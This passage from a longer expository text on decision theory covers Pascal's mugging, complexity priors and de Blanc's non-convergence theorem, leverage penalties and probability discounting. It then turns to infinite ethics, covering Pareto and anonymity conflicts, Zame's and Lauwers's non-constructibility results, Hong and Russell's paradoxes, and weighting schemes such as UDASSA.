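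## Pascal's mugging and priors over simple hypotheses

Lin's troubles came from a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, but a single finite prize can also cause trouble if it is large enough. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless paid five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by any probability that comes to mind barely reduces it.

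### A finite promise

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres. Pascal maximizes expected utility, and his utility is the number of happy days he lives, with no upper limit. The wallet is worth one happy day to him.

The mugger first promises to return double the value of the wallet, then ten times its value. Pascal turns down both offers and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 1,000, so the mugger raises the promise to 2,000 times. Pascal refuses again because he finds the larger promise less credible, since he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres.

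The mugger then claims to be a magician who can deliver any finite amount of utility. Pascal assigns a probability of 10^-16 to this being true and the mugger keeping any promise, however extravagant. The mugger promises 10^18 happy days. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's fatal step was to give one probability for every possible promise. After that, the mugger only had to name a large enough number.

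Yudkowsky argues that the problem remains even if the mugger might instead punish people who pay, because the chance that he punishes paying and the chance that he punishes refusing would have to cancel exactly. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the slightest difference between them determines which choice has the higher expected utility, and what the mugger says is at least weak evidence for one or the other.

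The name "Pascal's mugging" alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies belief in God. But many possible gods could offer infinite rewards for incompatible behaviour, and then every option has the same infinite expected utility. Finite expected utilities can still differ, however large they are. When Bostrom's Pascal says he has doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that the offer involves none.

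| Gamble | Possible prizes | Size of prizes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's wager | one | infinite | infinite |
| Bostrom's mugging | one | 10^18 | 99 |
| St. Petersburg gamble | infinitely many | finite, without limit | infinite |

The expected utility in Bostrom's mugging is finite, and someone whose utility had an upper limit of 10^19 would still pay. The mugging is therefore an objection to what expected utility recommends, while the St. Petersburg gamble also raises the question of whether an expected utility exists. The objection doesn't require magic, since the mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks for a pint of beer and relies on the minute chance that an everyday action will change the long-term future of humanity.

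### Short programs, enormous numbers

Pascal might try to avoid the mugging by choosing his probabilities more carefully. One well-known method, Solomonoff induction, treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates observations. A program's prior probability halves with every additional bit of length, so a 20-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a million. The length of the shortest program that generates something is its Kolmogorov complexity.

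This penalty on complexity seems strict, and it may be enough for moderately large promises. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, considers a promise to save 10^100 lives. Specifying the magician, the magician's motives and the laws of a higher universe could easily take more than 332 bits. Since 2^-332 is about 10^-100, the promise would then have an expected value of less than one life. Yudkowsky therefore thinks Bostrom's 10^18 days are too few to show the real difficulty.

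If the mugger promises a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros), the hypothesis would have to be more than 10^100 bits long for its prior probability to offset that number, yet it can be stated in a few words. The prior penalizes the length of a program but not its running time or memory use, and a short program can calculate an enormous number. If adding an arrow to 3↑↑3 lengthens the program by ten bits, the prior probability falls by a factor of 1,024, but the number of lives grows from 7.6 trillion to an exponential tower of 7.6 trillion threes.

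The same prior causes no such problem for beliefs. The predicted probability of an observation is the average of its probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the prior. Unlike utilities, these probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1, so longer programs contribute less and less and the total converges.

One could also penalize hypotheses for running time and memory. Yudkowsky calls this a hack and asks whether hypotheses that need more computation are really less likely to be true. Simulating small lights on a painted backdrop takes far less computation than simulating a universe of galaxies, so a strong penalty would favour the backdrop.

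### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc proved that a large class of priors has this defect, even if no mugger ever appears. The version in de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, is the simpler one. Picture a machine with infinitely many numbered buttons, each of which always displays the same whole number. An agent has tried finitely many buttons and is considering a new one. Its utility depends on the number that the machine displays. The theorem makes three assumptions:

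- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far.
- A computer can calculate a positive lower bound on each rule's probability from the number of a program for that rule. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The absolute value of the utility function is always at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

It follows that the expected utility of pressing the new button does not converge. The proof finds infinitely many rules whose probability times utility is at least 1 in size:

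1. Number all the programs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the new button, leaving out programs that never stop.
2. For any computable function F, B(n) is at least F(n) for infinitely many n. Otherwise, after adding a constant, some computable F would be larger than B everywhere. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees a program that uses its own number, p, and outputs F(p). That program is one of the first p programs, so B(p) is at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
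3. Turn each program into a rule for the machine. The rule reproduces the known results for the old buttons. For the new one, it runs the program and then searches for a number whose utility is at least as large as the program's output.
4. Each of these rules has a computable lower bound on its probability. Let q(n) be the largest reciprocal of these bounds for the first n programs. Since q is computable, B(n) is at least q(n) for infinitely many n.
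5. For each such n, the program with the largest output yields a rule with a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/q(n). The product is at least 1.

B(n) grows without limit, so this produces infinitely many different rules, and a series with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge. Conversely, a bounded utility function always has a finite expected utility. So for computable utility functions, expected utility converges under these priors exactly when utility is bounded.

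A steeper prior doesn't help if it still has a computable lower bound. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) gives an example in which program number i has a weight of 2^-i. The theorem still applies to this prior, even though a 100-bit program, numbered around 10^30, has a weight of roughly 2^(−10^30), far below Solomonoff's 2^-100.

The 2009 paper also replaces single button presses with policies, which specify what an agent will do after any history of observations. Utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of observations. If it has no upper limit, in a sense that a computer can verify, every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, every expected utility is undefined. Pascal can't avoid this problem by refusing to pay muggers, because refusing is also a policy.

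De Blanc admits that it is questionable to let utility depend only on observations, which resembles caring about one's perceptions of family and friends rather than about the people themselves. A utility function that depends on something else might escape the theorem, but a similar theorem could apply to it. Another way to avoid the theorem is to exclude some computable hypotheses, but one would then have to justify giving them zero probability.

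An uncomputable utility function could also have a finite expectation. De Blanc's example is a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent observes. Its expectation is finite under the 2^-i prior because program number i is only about log2 i bits long. But this depends on the prior, since the expected complexity would be infinite if the weights halved with each additional bit of program length.

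De Blanc considers bounded utility the simplest remedy. It guarantees that every policy has a finite expected utility, but not that one policy is best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments, to utility functions other than a sum of rewards. The paper requires the utility function to be continuous, because otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, suppose that taking an action for the first time at step t has utility 1 − 1/2^t and never taking it has utility 0. This function is bounded, but waiting one more step before acting always gives a higher utility.

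### Leverage penalties

The economist Robin Hanson suggested assigning larger promises proportionally lower probabilities. If one person's decision determines the fate of N people, a person picked at random has roughly a 1/N chance of being the one who decides. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty. With the penalty, a promise to save N lives is worth about one life before Pascal sees any evidence, whatever N is.

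The obvious worry is that no evidence could overcome such a penalty. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky to prove the magic is real, and the listener replies that a prior probability of one over a googolplex is still far too small for this evidence to overcome. Later the listener rejects a colleague's simple, well-confirmed theory of dark energy because it implies that humanity could create a googolplex of people.

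The penalty is less of a problem at the scale of the known universe. Suppose the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life and depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being one of these humans at about 10^-68. Overcoming this prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around a room on Earth.

If the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives, the listener can pay without believing the mugger. Let N be the number of lives promised. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability of honesty rises from 1/N to about a billion times 1/N. Multiplying by N gives an expected billion lives for five dollars, so the decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise. Yudkowsky finds this more sensible than ignoring the sky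 but is uneasy about paying five dollars for something so improbable.

De Blanc's theorem does not apply to Hanson's penalty, which violates the theorem's second assumption, that the probabilities have a computable lower bound. If the probability of a rule is never more than a constant divided by its utility, then the product of the two never exceeds that constant. De Blanc's construction would produce larger products if the probabilities had a computable lower bound, so they cannot have one.

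The leverage penalty limits every term of the expected utility, but the sum can still be infinite. Suppose that outcome n (n = 1, 2, 3, ...) has utility 2^n and probability 1/2^n, as in the St. Petersburg gamble. These probabilities satisfy the penalty and add up to one, but every term of the expected utility is 1, so the sum diverges.

Yudkowsky therefore combines this penalty with the complexity penalty. If we take 1/2^n as the complexity factor for outcome n, the outcome's weight becomes 1/2^n × 1/2^n = 1/4^n. The weights add up to 1/3, so multiplying them by 3 gives probabilities.

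| n | Utility | Probability, leverage only | Term | Probability, both penalties | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/16 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 3/64 | 0.375 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Total | | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 3 |

The division by utility cancels when we calculate the expectation, which leaves only the complexity factors, and these have a finite sum.

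This works if the penalty scales with utility, but Hanson bases it on the number of people affected. Suppose outcome n affects 2^n people and someone's utility is the square of that number, 4^n. With both penalties, every term is then 3/4^n × 4^n = 3, and the sum is infinite again. Penalizing utility itself would restore convergence, but people with identical evidence would have to hold different beliefs because they want different things. Hanson's counting argument doesn't justify this. Yudkowsky knows of no better prior than the combined one but calls the problem wide open.

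### Ignoring small probabilities

Pascal could instead keep his probabilities but refuse to act on the smallest ones. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this for the St. Petersburg gamble. Monton (2019) argues in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility* that we should ignore very small probabilities. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that we are allowed to ignore them but don't have to.

Ignoring hypotheses with a probability below one in a million also blocks de Blanc's conclusion, if the cutoff applies to each hypothesis separately. At most a million hypotheses can meet that cutoff, and a sum of finitely many utilities is finite.

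The threshold is hard to place. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) collects several proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion and allows it to vary between people.

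Monton's threshold would let Bostrom's Pascal keep his wallet, because Pascal gave a probability of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger would keep his promise. But Pascal had just given a probability of one in a quadrillion that the mugger had magic powers. If he had used the same figure for the promise, it would have been above the threshold and he would have lost his wallet. With unbounded utility, a prize whose probability is above the threshold can still outweigh a certain good if the prize is large enough.

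Whether a probability threshold excludes an outcome also depends on how the outcomes are described. Each sequence of 51 coin flips has a probability of about one in 2.25 quadrillion, so Monton's threshold would exclude every sequence, yet one of them must occur. Kosonen suggests treating outcomes with the same utility as one outcome, but this fails if every sequence pays a slightly different amount. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that defenders need a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to keep, and that some procedures let tiny probabilities dominate again.

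A better version arranges the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the two extremes, up to a small total probability. It keeps nearly all the coin sequences. Pruss (2022) proposes such a procedure and uses it to answer another objection, that small chances add up. If Pascal receives 10^16 independent offers, each with a 10^-16 chance of success, accepting them all gives him a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Pruss would ignore the extreme outcomes of a whole policy rather than those of each decision, so the 63 percent chance would count. Whether Pascal should accept tonight's offer then depends on how many more he expects.

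Small chances can also add up across people. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air above a celebrating crowd. Everyone enjoys the excitement, and each person's risk of injury is small enough to ignore. If we judge the risks person by person, the shot looks better for everyone, even though the bullet will probably hit somebody.

More generally, people who ignore small probabilities can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) traces this to violations of the axioms of expected utility theory.

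Suppose that Pascal ignores probabilities below one in a million. He has a ticket with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of winning 4 million units of utility, so he values it at 6 units. If it wins, someone will offer to exchange the prize for a coin flip that gives 10 million units on heads and nothing on tails. Pascal knows he would accept, because the flip has an expected utility of 5 million and a probability of 1/2 is far above his threshold. But before the draw, accepting the exchange would give him only a 0.75-in-a-million chance of 10 million, which he ignores. So he gives up one unit of utility to cancel the exchange offer. He could have kept both the ticket and that unit by turning the exchange down.

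Lin paid to keep a stranger away for a similar reason, but Pascal's loss, unlike hers, doesn't require infinitely many prizes. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would value the ticket with the exchange at 7.5 units and welcome the offer.

Pascal could decide beforehand to refuse the exchange and stick to that decision. Kosonen uses another case to show the consequences of such resolve. A ticket has a two-in-a-million chance of leading to a gamble and otherwise brings a trivial gain. The gamble has a 49 percent chance of catastrophe and a 51 percent chance of the same trivial gain. If the ticket leads to the gamble, someone will offer to cancel it, which would leave Pascal with neither gain nor loss.

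Before the draw, the chance of catastrophe is 0.98 in a million, so Pascal ignores it and would pay a little to prevent the offer. To avoid paying, he would have to resolve to face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe for a trivial gain. Kosonen finds no plausible way for people who ignore small probabilities to avoid this kind of exploitation.

They will also pay a fixed amount to raise a probability from just below the threshold to just above it, however small the increase. This is an example of what Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call timidity. Kosonen considers this less serious because the buyer at least gets something. She also grants that maximizers with unbounded utility accept gambles they are almost certain to lose, as in Pascal's mugging.

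### The exponential mugging

All these replies concern expected utility. Exponentiating the utilities produces a far more severe mugging with modest numbers. Suppose an outcome has a base probability of 10^-30 and a utility of 1,000, and every other outcome has utility 0. The improbable outcome adds 10^-30 × 1,000 = 10^-27 to the expected utility under the base distribution. At β = 1, its weight in the partition function is 10^-30 × exp(1,000), or about 10^404, while the other outcomes together have a weight of about 1.

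| Utility of the improbable outcome | Term in expected utility | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-29 | 2 × 10^-26 |
| 69.1 | 7 × 10^-29 | 1 |
| 100 | 10^-28 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 1,000 | 10^-27 | 2 × 10^404 |

In expected utility, an outcome with probability 10^-30 would need a utility of 10^30 to contribute as much as a certain outcome of utility 1. In the partition function, a utility of 69.1 is enough to match the weight of all other outcomes combined, because exp(69.1) is about 10^30. With a utility of 1,000, the preference distribution gives the outcome a probability within 10^-400 of one. The partition function is still finite, and the distribution is well defined.

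This describes a sensible choice if the chooser can bring the outcome about and gives up utility only for the information needed to select it. For example, a random setting of a safe with thirty ten-digit dials opens it with probability 10^-30, but someone who knows the combination only has to set thirty digits, which amounts to 69.1 nats of information. If the contents are worth 1,000 units of utility and each nat uses up one unit (β = 1), opening the safe yields a net gain of about 931. It is then reasonable to put nearly all the probability on opening it, even though a random setting would almost never do so.

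Pascal is in a different position because he can only accept or refuse the mugger's bet, and neither choice makes the mugger more likely to keep his promise. If the wallet is worth 1 unit of utility and the mugger offers a 10^-30 chance of 1,000 units, accepting has an expected utility of 10^-27 − 1, or almost exactly −1. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so an expected-utility maximizer refuses.

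Even if Pascal faces an information penalty for departing from an even chance of accepting, he controls only the probabilities of his two acts, so the exponential weights apply to the acts and depend on their expected utilities. The weights are exp(−1) = 0.37 for accepting and exp(0) = 1 for refusing. He therefore accepts with probability 0.37/1.37 = 0.27, and the calculation does not use the figure of 10^404.

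Pascal would accept with certainty if he maximized the expectation of exp(utility). But that exponential would then be his utility function by the ordinary definition, and the prize would be worth about 10^434 to him rather than 1,000.

The remedies for the ordinary mugging don't always work for the partition function. A threshold of one in 2 quadrillion removes the 10^-30 outcome, but would keep an outcome of utility 1,000 with probability 10^-10, whose weight is about 10^424. The combined leverage and complexity penalties gave probabilities of 3/4^n to outcomes with utilities 2^n, and an expected utility of 3. The partition function then sums 3 × exp(β × 2^n)/4^n over n, which is infinite for every positive β. To make it finite, the probability of a promise would have to fall exponentially with its utility, so that doubling the utility of an already improbable promise would roughly square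 its probability.

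## Infinite worlds and equal weights for infinitely many people

In a world with infinitely many people, total welfare can be infinite before we assign any probabilities. The St. Petersburg gamble and Pascal's mugging, by contrast, involve a coin and an improbable promise, respectively.

### An infinite total without a gamble

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) calls a world canonically infinite if infinitely many things in it, such as lives, experiences or societies, are good by at least some fixed positive amount, and infinitely many are bad by at least that amount. He thinks the cosmological evidence tentatively suggests that our world is like this. If space is infinite and contains infinitely many planets, it almost certainly contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones.

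Anyone who judges worlds by their total welfare then faces what Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis. A person can do only a finite amount of good or harm, which doesn't change an infinite total. Ending a famine and causing one would leave the world with the same infinite amount of happiness and the same infinite amount of misery. The net total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Doubting the cosmology doesn't avoid the problem, because even a 1 percent chance of an infinite world makes the expected amount of happiness infinite whatever anyone does.

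Limiting how well a single life can go doesn't help either. If nobody's welfare exceeds 1 but infinitely many people have a welfare of 0.5, the sum 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + … still diverges. The partition function diverged in the same way when every whole number had utility 0, because it had too many terms, although none was large.

Bostrom points out that people who add up welfare can't use one reply to Pascal's wager. Someone offered the wager can say that they don't value heaven infinitely, and nobody can prove them wrong about their own preferences. But people who add up welfare assign only finite values to ordinary lives, and the infinite value follows from adding up infinitely many of them.

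### Totals and averages

Impartiality seems to require giving every person the same weight. Equal weights on infinitely many people cannot be normalized, just as there is no uniform distribution on the whole numbers. Up to this point, infinite ethics and the missing preference distribution involve the same mathematics.

But a total doesn't need normalized weights. If person n has a welfare of 1/2^n and everyone has a weight of 1, the weights add up to infinity, yet the total welfare is 1. Even when two totals are infinite, the difference between them may be finite. Consider two streams, in which each position stands for a person and each number for that person's welfare:

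(1, 1, 1, 1, …)

(0, 1, 1, 1, …)

Both totals are infinite, but subtracting the second stream from the first, person by person, leaves 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1. Wentworth removed the infinite constant from code lengths in much the same way. (Ord gets the same difference by giving the two streams different infinite totals.)

Many real choices may be this simple. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that many ways of extending total welfare to infinite worlds let us reason as if only the finite part we can affect existed. They also describe improbable physical scenarios in which our actions have infinitely many predictable effects, and these cases remain unsolved.

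Subtraction stops working when infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. Bostrom gives this pair, originally as days in the life of an immortal:

(3, 2, 3, 2, …)

(4, 0, 4, 0, …)

The second stream is better by 1 for everyone in an odd position and worse by 2 for everyone in an even position, so the total gain and the total loss are both infinite. The first stream averages 2.5 and the second averages 2, which seems to show that the first is better.

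An average, however, needs normalized weights. It gives each of the first N people a weight of 1/N and then lets N grow, so the result can depend on the order in which people are listed. Suppose we list three people from odd positions for every one from an even position. Everyone still appears eventually, but the averages are now (3 + 3 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2.75 and (4 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3. The second stream now has the higher average, although nobody's welfare has changed.

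Bostrom considers fixing the order by using the average value per unit of space and time, which works if the universe is roughly uniform on a large scale. This has an advantage over only ranking worlds because it gives each world a number, which we can multiply by a probability when the results of an action are uncertain. The drawback is that the average depends on where people live as well as how well they live. The average also stays the same if only finitely many people's lives change. It is 1 for both (1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, …), so it doesn't solve the problem of paralysis.

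### Improvement and rearrangement

Two principles about welfare seem unproblematic when the population is finite. The Pareto principle holds that one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Anonymity holds that two worlds are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare.

Pareto ranks (1, 1, 1, …) above (0, 1, 1, …). Anonymity does not contradict this, because every rearrangement of the second stream still leaves one person at 0. A conflict requires infinitely many people at both levels:

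(1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

(1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

Only the second person changes, from 0 to 1, so Pareto ranks the second stream higher. But each stream has infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros. We can pair every person at 1 in the first stream with a person at 1 in the second, and do the same for the zeros, with nobody left over. The second stream is therefore a rearrangement of the first, so by anonymity they are equally good.

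In a more striking case, given by Hamkins and Montero in 2000, there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, including negative levels, and everyone then gains 1. Everyone is better off, yet there is still exactly one person at each level.

One response is to give up Pareto, perhaps because only the overall pattern of good and bad lives matters, not who lives which life. Askell (2018), however, argues in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that rankings of infinite worlds should respect Pareto. The usual way to keep Pareto is to weaken anonymity to finite anonymity, which covers only rearrangements of finitely many people. This removes the conflict because a finite rearrangement affects only the first N people for some N, and whenever N is at least 2, the second stream has one more person at 1 among those N.

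### Rankings that nobody can write down

Finite anonymity and Pareto are compatible, but together they leave many pairs of streams unranked. For example, no rearrangement of finitely many people makes (1, 0, 1, 0, …) at least as good for everyone as (0, 1, 0, 1, …), or the reverse. Economists have therefore asked whether any ranking could satisfy both principles and compare every pair of streams.

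Zame (2007) recounts the early answers in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no such ranking is continuous. Roughly, a ranking is continuous if tiny changes in everyone's welfare never suddenly reverse it. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such ranking can come from assigning each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. But Lars-Gunnar Svensson had already shown in 1980 that such rankings exist. He started with the comparisons that the two principles settle and extended them to all the others.

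The extension relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once even if no rule specifies them. Most ordinary analysis needs only a weaker axiom, dependent choice, which allows an infinite sequence of choices, each possibly depending on the one before. Zame showed that dependent choice and the other standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that such a ranking exists.

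The proof imagines drawing two streams at random, with each person's welfare spread evenly between 0 and 1. It then supposes, for contradiction, that "the first stream is better" has a probability:

1. Rearranging finitely many people doesn't change which stream is better. A standard theorem, the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, implies that an event with this property has probability 0 or 1.
2. "The first is better" and "the second is better" are equally probable by symmetry. They can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0, and almost every pair is a tie.
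3. There must then be some stream that ties with almost every other. Call it S.
4. Choose a small increase in welfare for each person, such that more than half of all streams have room for every increase. The improved streams also make up more than half, because the increases only shift the original streams.
5. Almost all the original streams tie with S, so by Pareto their improved versions are better than S. But almost all the improved streams must also tie with S, which is impossible.

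The set of pairs in which one stream is at least as good as the other is therefore nonmeasurable, meaning that it has no well-defined probability. Robert Solovay had shown in 1970 that dependent choice and the other standard axioms are consistent with every set of real numbers being measurable, and hence with there being no such ranking. Zame showed that even with the full axiom of choice, no explicitly defined ranking can be proved to have all the required properties.

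Zame also made the stronger claim that almost all pairs are ties under every such ranking. Greinecker and Nielsen refute this in a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, where they slightly change Svensson's method to produce a ranking with almost no ties. Zame's mistake was to apply step 2 to rankings for which "the first is better" has no defined probability. The proof by contradiction is unaffected because it assumes that the probability exists.

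Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion without probabilities, for streams that contain only zeros and ones. Take an infinite list of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and let each number start a new block of people. Then put the blocks alternately into two groups:

- **Group A:** 1, 4–7, 16–31, 64–127, …
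- **Group B:** 2–3, 8–15, 32–63, …

We label the list "yes" if the ranking prefers giving group B welfare 1 and everyone else 0 over giving group A welfare 1 and everyone else 0. Suppose the label is "yes" and we delete the number 1 from the list. The first block is now 2–3, so the old group B becomes the new group A, and the old group A, without its first person, becomes the new group B. The ranking still prefers the old group B, which is now group A, so the label becomes "no".

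Suppose instead that the ranking prefers group A. Deleting 1, 8 and 16 leaves the list 2, 4, 32, 64, …. The new group A is the old group B without people 8–15. The new group B contains 28 of the first 31 people, while the old group A contained 21, and the two groups are identical after that. By Pareto and finite anonymity, the new group B is at least as good as the old group A, so the label changes from "no" to "yes". If the ranking ties groups A and B, first deleting other numbers breaks the tie.

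So every infinite list contains infinite sublists with both labels. Such a labelling is called a non-Ramsey set, after Frank Ramsey, who proved that nothing similar can happen when the labels are attached to groups of a fixed finite size. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that proving that a non-Ramsey set exists also takes more than dependent choice.

An explicit ranking that respects both Pareto and finite anonymity must therefore leave some streams uncompared. These gaps may be tolerable, since nobody has to choose between all possible worlds. The results assume that each world's contents are certain, and uncertainty creates a separate conflict.

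### Pareto against dominance

Hong and Russell's *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (2024) begins with a hotel that has one guest for each whole number. The manager can let a single St. Petersburg game decide everyone's happiness, with every guest receiving 2^n units if the first heads comes on flip n. Or the manager can choose a safe option that gives 2 units to the first guest, 4 to the second, 8 to the third and so on. The game seems better for each guest, because its expected value is infinite and the safe option's is finite. But the safe option seems to turn out better however the coin lands. If the first heads comes on flip 3, for example, the game gives everyone 8 units, while the safe option would have given less to only two guests and more to infinitely many.

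This version needs people who can enjoy unlimited happiness. Hong and Russell's second example needs only cake. A red team and a blue team each consist of infinitely many cohorts, and cohort n of each team has 2^(n²) people: 2, then 16, then 512 and so on. There are two options:

- **One Team Wins:** a coin flip selects a team. Another coin is then flipped until it lands heads, and if this happens on flip n, everyone in cohort n of the selected team gets a cake.
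- **Both Teams Can Win:** nobody gets a cake if the first heads comes on flip 1. If it comes on flip n + 1, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets one.

Under either option, each person in cohort n has a 1/2^(n+1) chance of a cake. Hong and Russell use a form of Pareto for uncertain prospects, Ex Ante Pareto, which implies that two options are equally good if they are equally good for each person. But the number of cakes is always higher when one team wins:

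| First heads | Probability | One Team Wins | Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| flip 1 | 1/2 | 2 cakes | 0 cakes |
| flip 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| flip 3 | 1/8 | 512 | 32 |
| flip 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 1,024 |
| … | … | … | … |

Statewise dominance, the principle that an option sure to turn out better is better, therefore favours One Team Wins.

How the options compare depends on the order of addition, even though no outcome here has an infinite total and no person can gain more than one cake. If we first average the difference between the options over the coin flips, we get zero for each person, and infinitely many zeros add up to zero. But adding up the difference over people first gives a positive number for every result of the flips. The Pasadena game likewise had no expected value independent of the order of addition.

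The conflict doesn't depend on counting cakes or calculating expectations. Hong and Russell prove that Ex Ante Pareto and statewise dominance are inconsistent with two weak principles about trade-offs:

- **Interpersonal Compensation:** large enough benefits to some other finite group can make up for the loss of any benefit to a finite group.
- **Stochastic Compensation:** if someone loses a benefit that depended on one event, a large enough benefit in another event that is at least as probable can make up for it.

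Many egalitarians accept the first principle, and many people who are averse to risk or ignore small probabilities can accept the second. The four principles cannot all be true, and Hong and Russell consider it radical to reject any of them.

They spend the least time on statewise dominance. They argue that the point of ranking uncertain options is to get better outcomes, and that a theory doesn't serve this purpose if it ranks options wrongly when we already know which will turn out better.

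Someone could reject Stochastic Compensation by ignoring cases in which the coin takes unusually long to land heads, say more than 20 flips. People in cohort 20 could then win on flip 20 under the first option, but not on flip 21 under the second. The options would no longer be equally good for them, so Ex Ante Pareto would not apply. Yet both options give these people the same chance of winning, about one in 2 million. If the second option also gave everyone a hundred cakes when the first 20 flips were all tails, people in cohort 20 would have twice the chance of a hundred times as much cake, and this view would still rank the option lower for them.

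Rejecting Ex Ante Pareto means that an option can be better for every individual without being better overall. Some people accept this because they care about the pattern of welfare and not about who has it. Others might say that actual benefits to individuals matter but their chances of benefits do not. Hong and Russell reply that reducing everyone's risk of a harm could then make things worse, and we would need to know when it does.

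That leaves Interpersonal Compensation. It follows from finite anonymity, the principle that swapping two people's welfare leaves a world equally good, because we can always make up for one person's loss by giving someone else the same benefit and a little more. Anyone who rejects Interpersonal Compensation must therefore reject finite anonymity too. One way to do so is to hold that a world is better only if it is at least as good for everyone, but then rescuing a drowning child is not an improvement if the rescuer's shoes get muddy. The other main option is to give people unequal weights.

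### Weights that add up to one

Suppose everyone's welfare is between 0 and 1, and each person has a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted total is then finite for every world, and so is its expectation for every gamble over worlds. Hong and Russell note that ranking gambles by this expectation satisfies statewise dominance, Ex Ante Pareto and Stochastic Compensation. The ranking is also complete, and someone can write it down.

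If weights for infinitely many people add up to one, they cannot all be equal. For any positive weight, however small, only finitely many people can have at least that much, so the only question is who gets the large weights.

Economists often give later people less weight. Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible", but it can make the total weight of an infinite future finite. If the population is constant and the weight per person falls by 1 percent a year, the sum converges. If the population also grows by 2 percent a year, each year's total weight is 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 times the previous year's, and the sum diverges. Discounting has to more than offset population growth, just as β had to exceed a critical value when the number of outcomes grew exponentially as utility fell. An infinite past would cause another problem, because the same formula gives ever larger weights to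 earlier people.

Weights could instead fall with distance from a chosen point, in space or in both directions of time. If people are spread evenly through three-dimensional space, the number at about distance r grows like r². With weights of 1/r³, the people at about distance r have a total weight of about 1/r, so the sum over all distances diverges. With weights of 1/r⁴, it converges. But nothing in ethics or physics picks out the central point, and two people who each put themselves at the centre can disagree about which world is better.

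**Description length.** A third approach gives more weight to people who are easier to describe. The programmer Hal Finney set out the underlying theory in *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005), drawing on ideas from Wei Dai and others. The theory is usually called UDASSA, for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". Finney proposed it as an account of what exists and what observers should expect to experience, but some supporters also use its weights to add up welfare.

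The universal distribution penalizes complexity, as Solomonoff induction does. According to *Summary of UDASSA*, the distribution gives any pattern of information a weight of roughly 1/2 raised to the power of its Kolmogorov complexity. UDASSA applies the distribution to single moments of an observer's experience. For observers like us, the shortest program that produces such a moment probably has one part that generates a universe from simple laws and another that finds the observer in it.

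Weighting only whole universes by simplicity would not be enough, because a universe with a short description could contain an enormous or infinite population. UDASSA also divides the weight among moments within each universe, so all the people in the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3 simulations would share a combined weight of at most one.

These weights need no central point, but they depend on which computer runs the programs. Switching to another universal computer changes every weight by at most a constant factor, but that factor may be large. If one computer needs 20 extra bits to imitate another, some weights could differ by a factor of about a million. No algorithm can calculate the weights exactly. People could also give their own welfare more weight by becoming easier to find. If a huge monument shortened the description of a nearby town by 10 bits, everyone in the town would count about 1,000 times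 as much.

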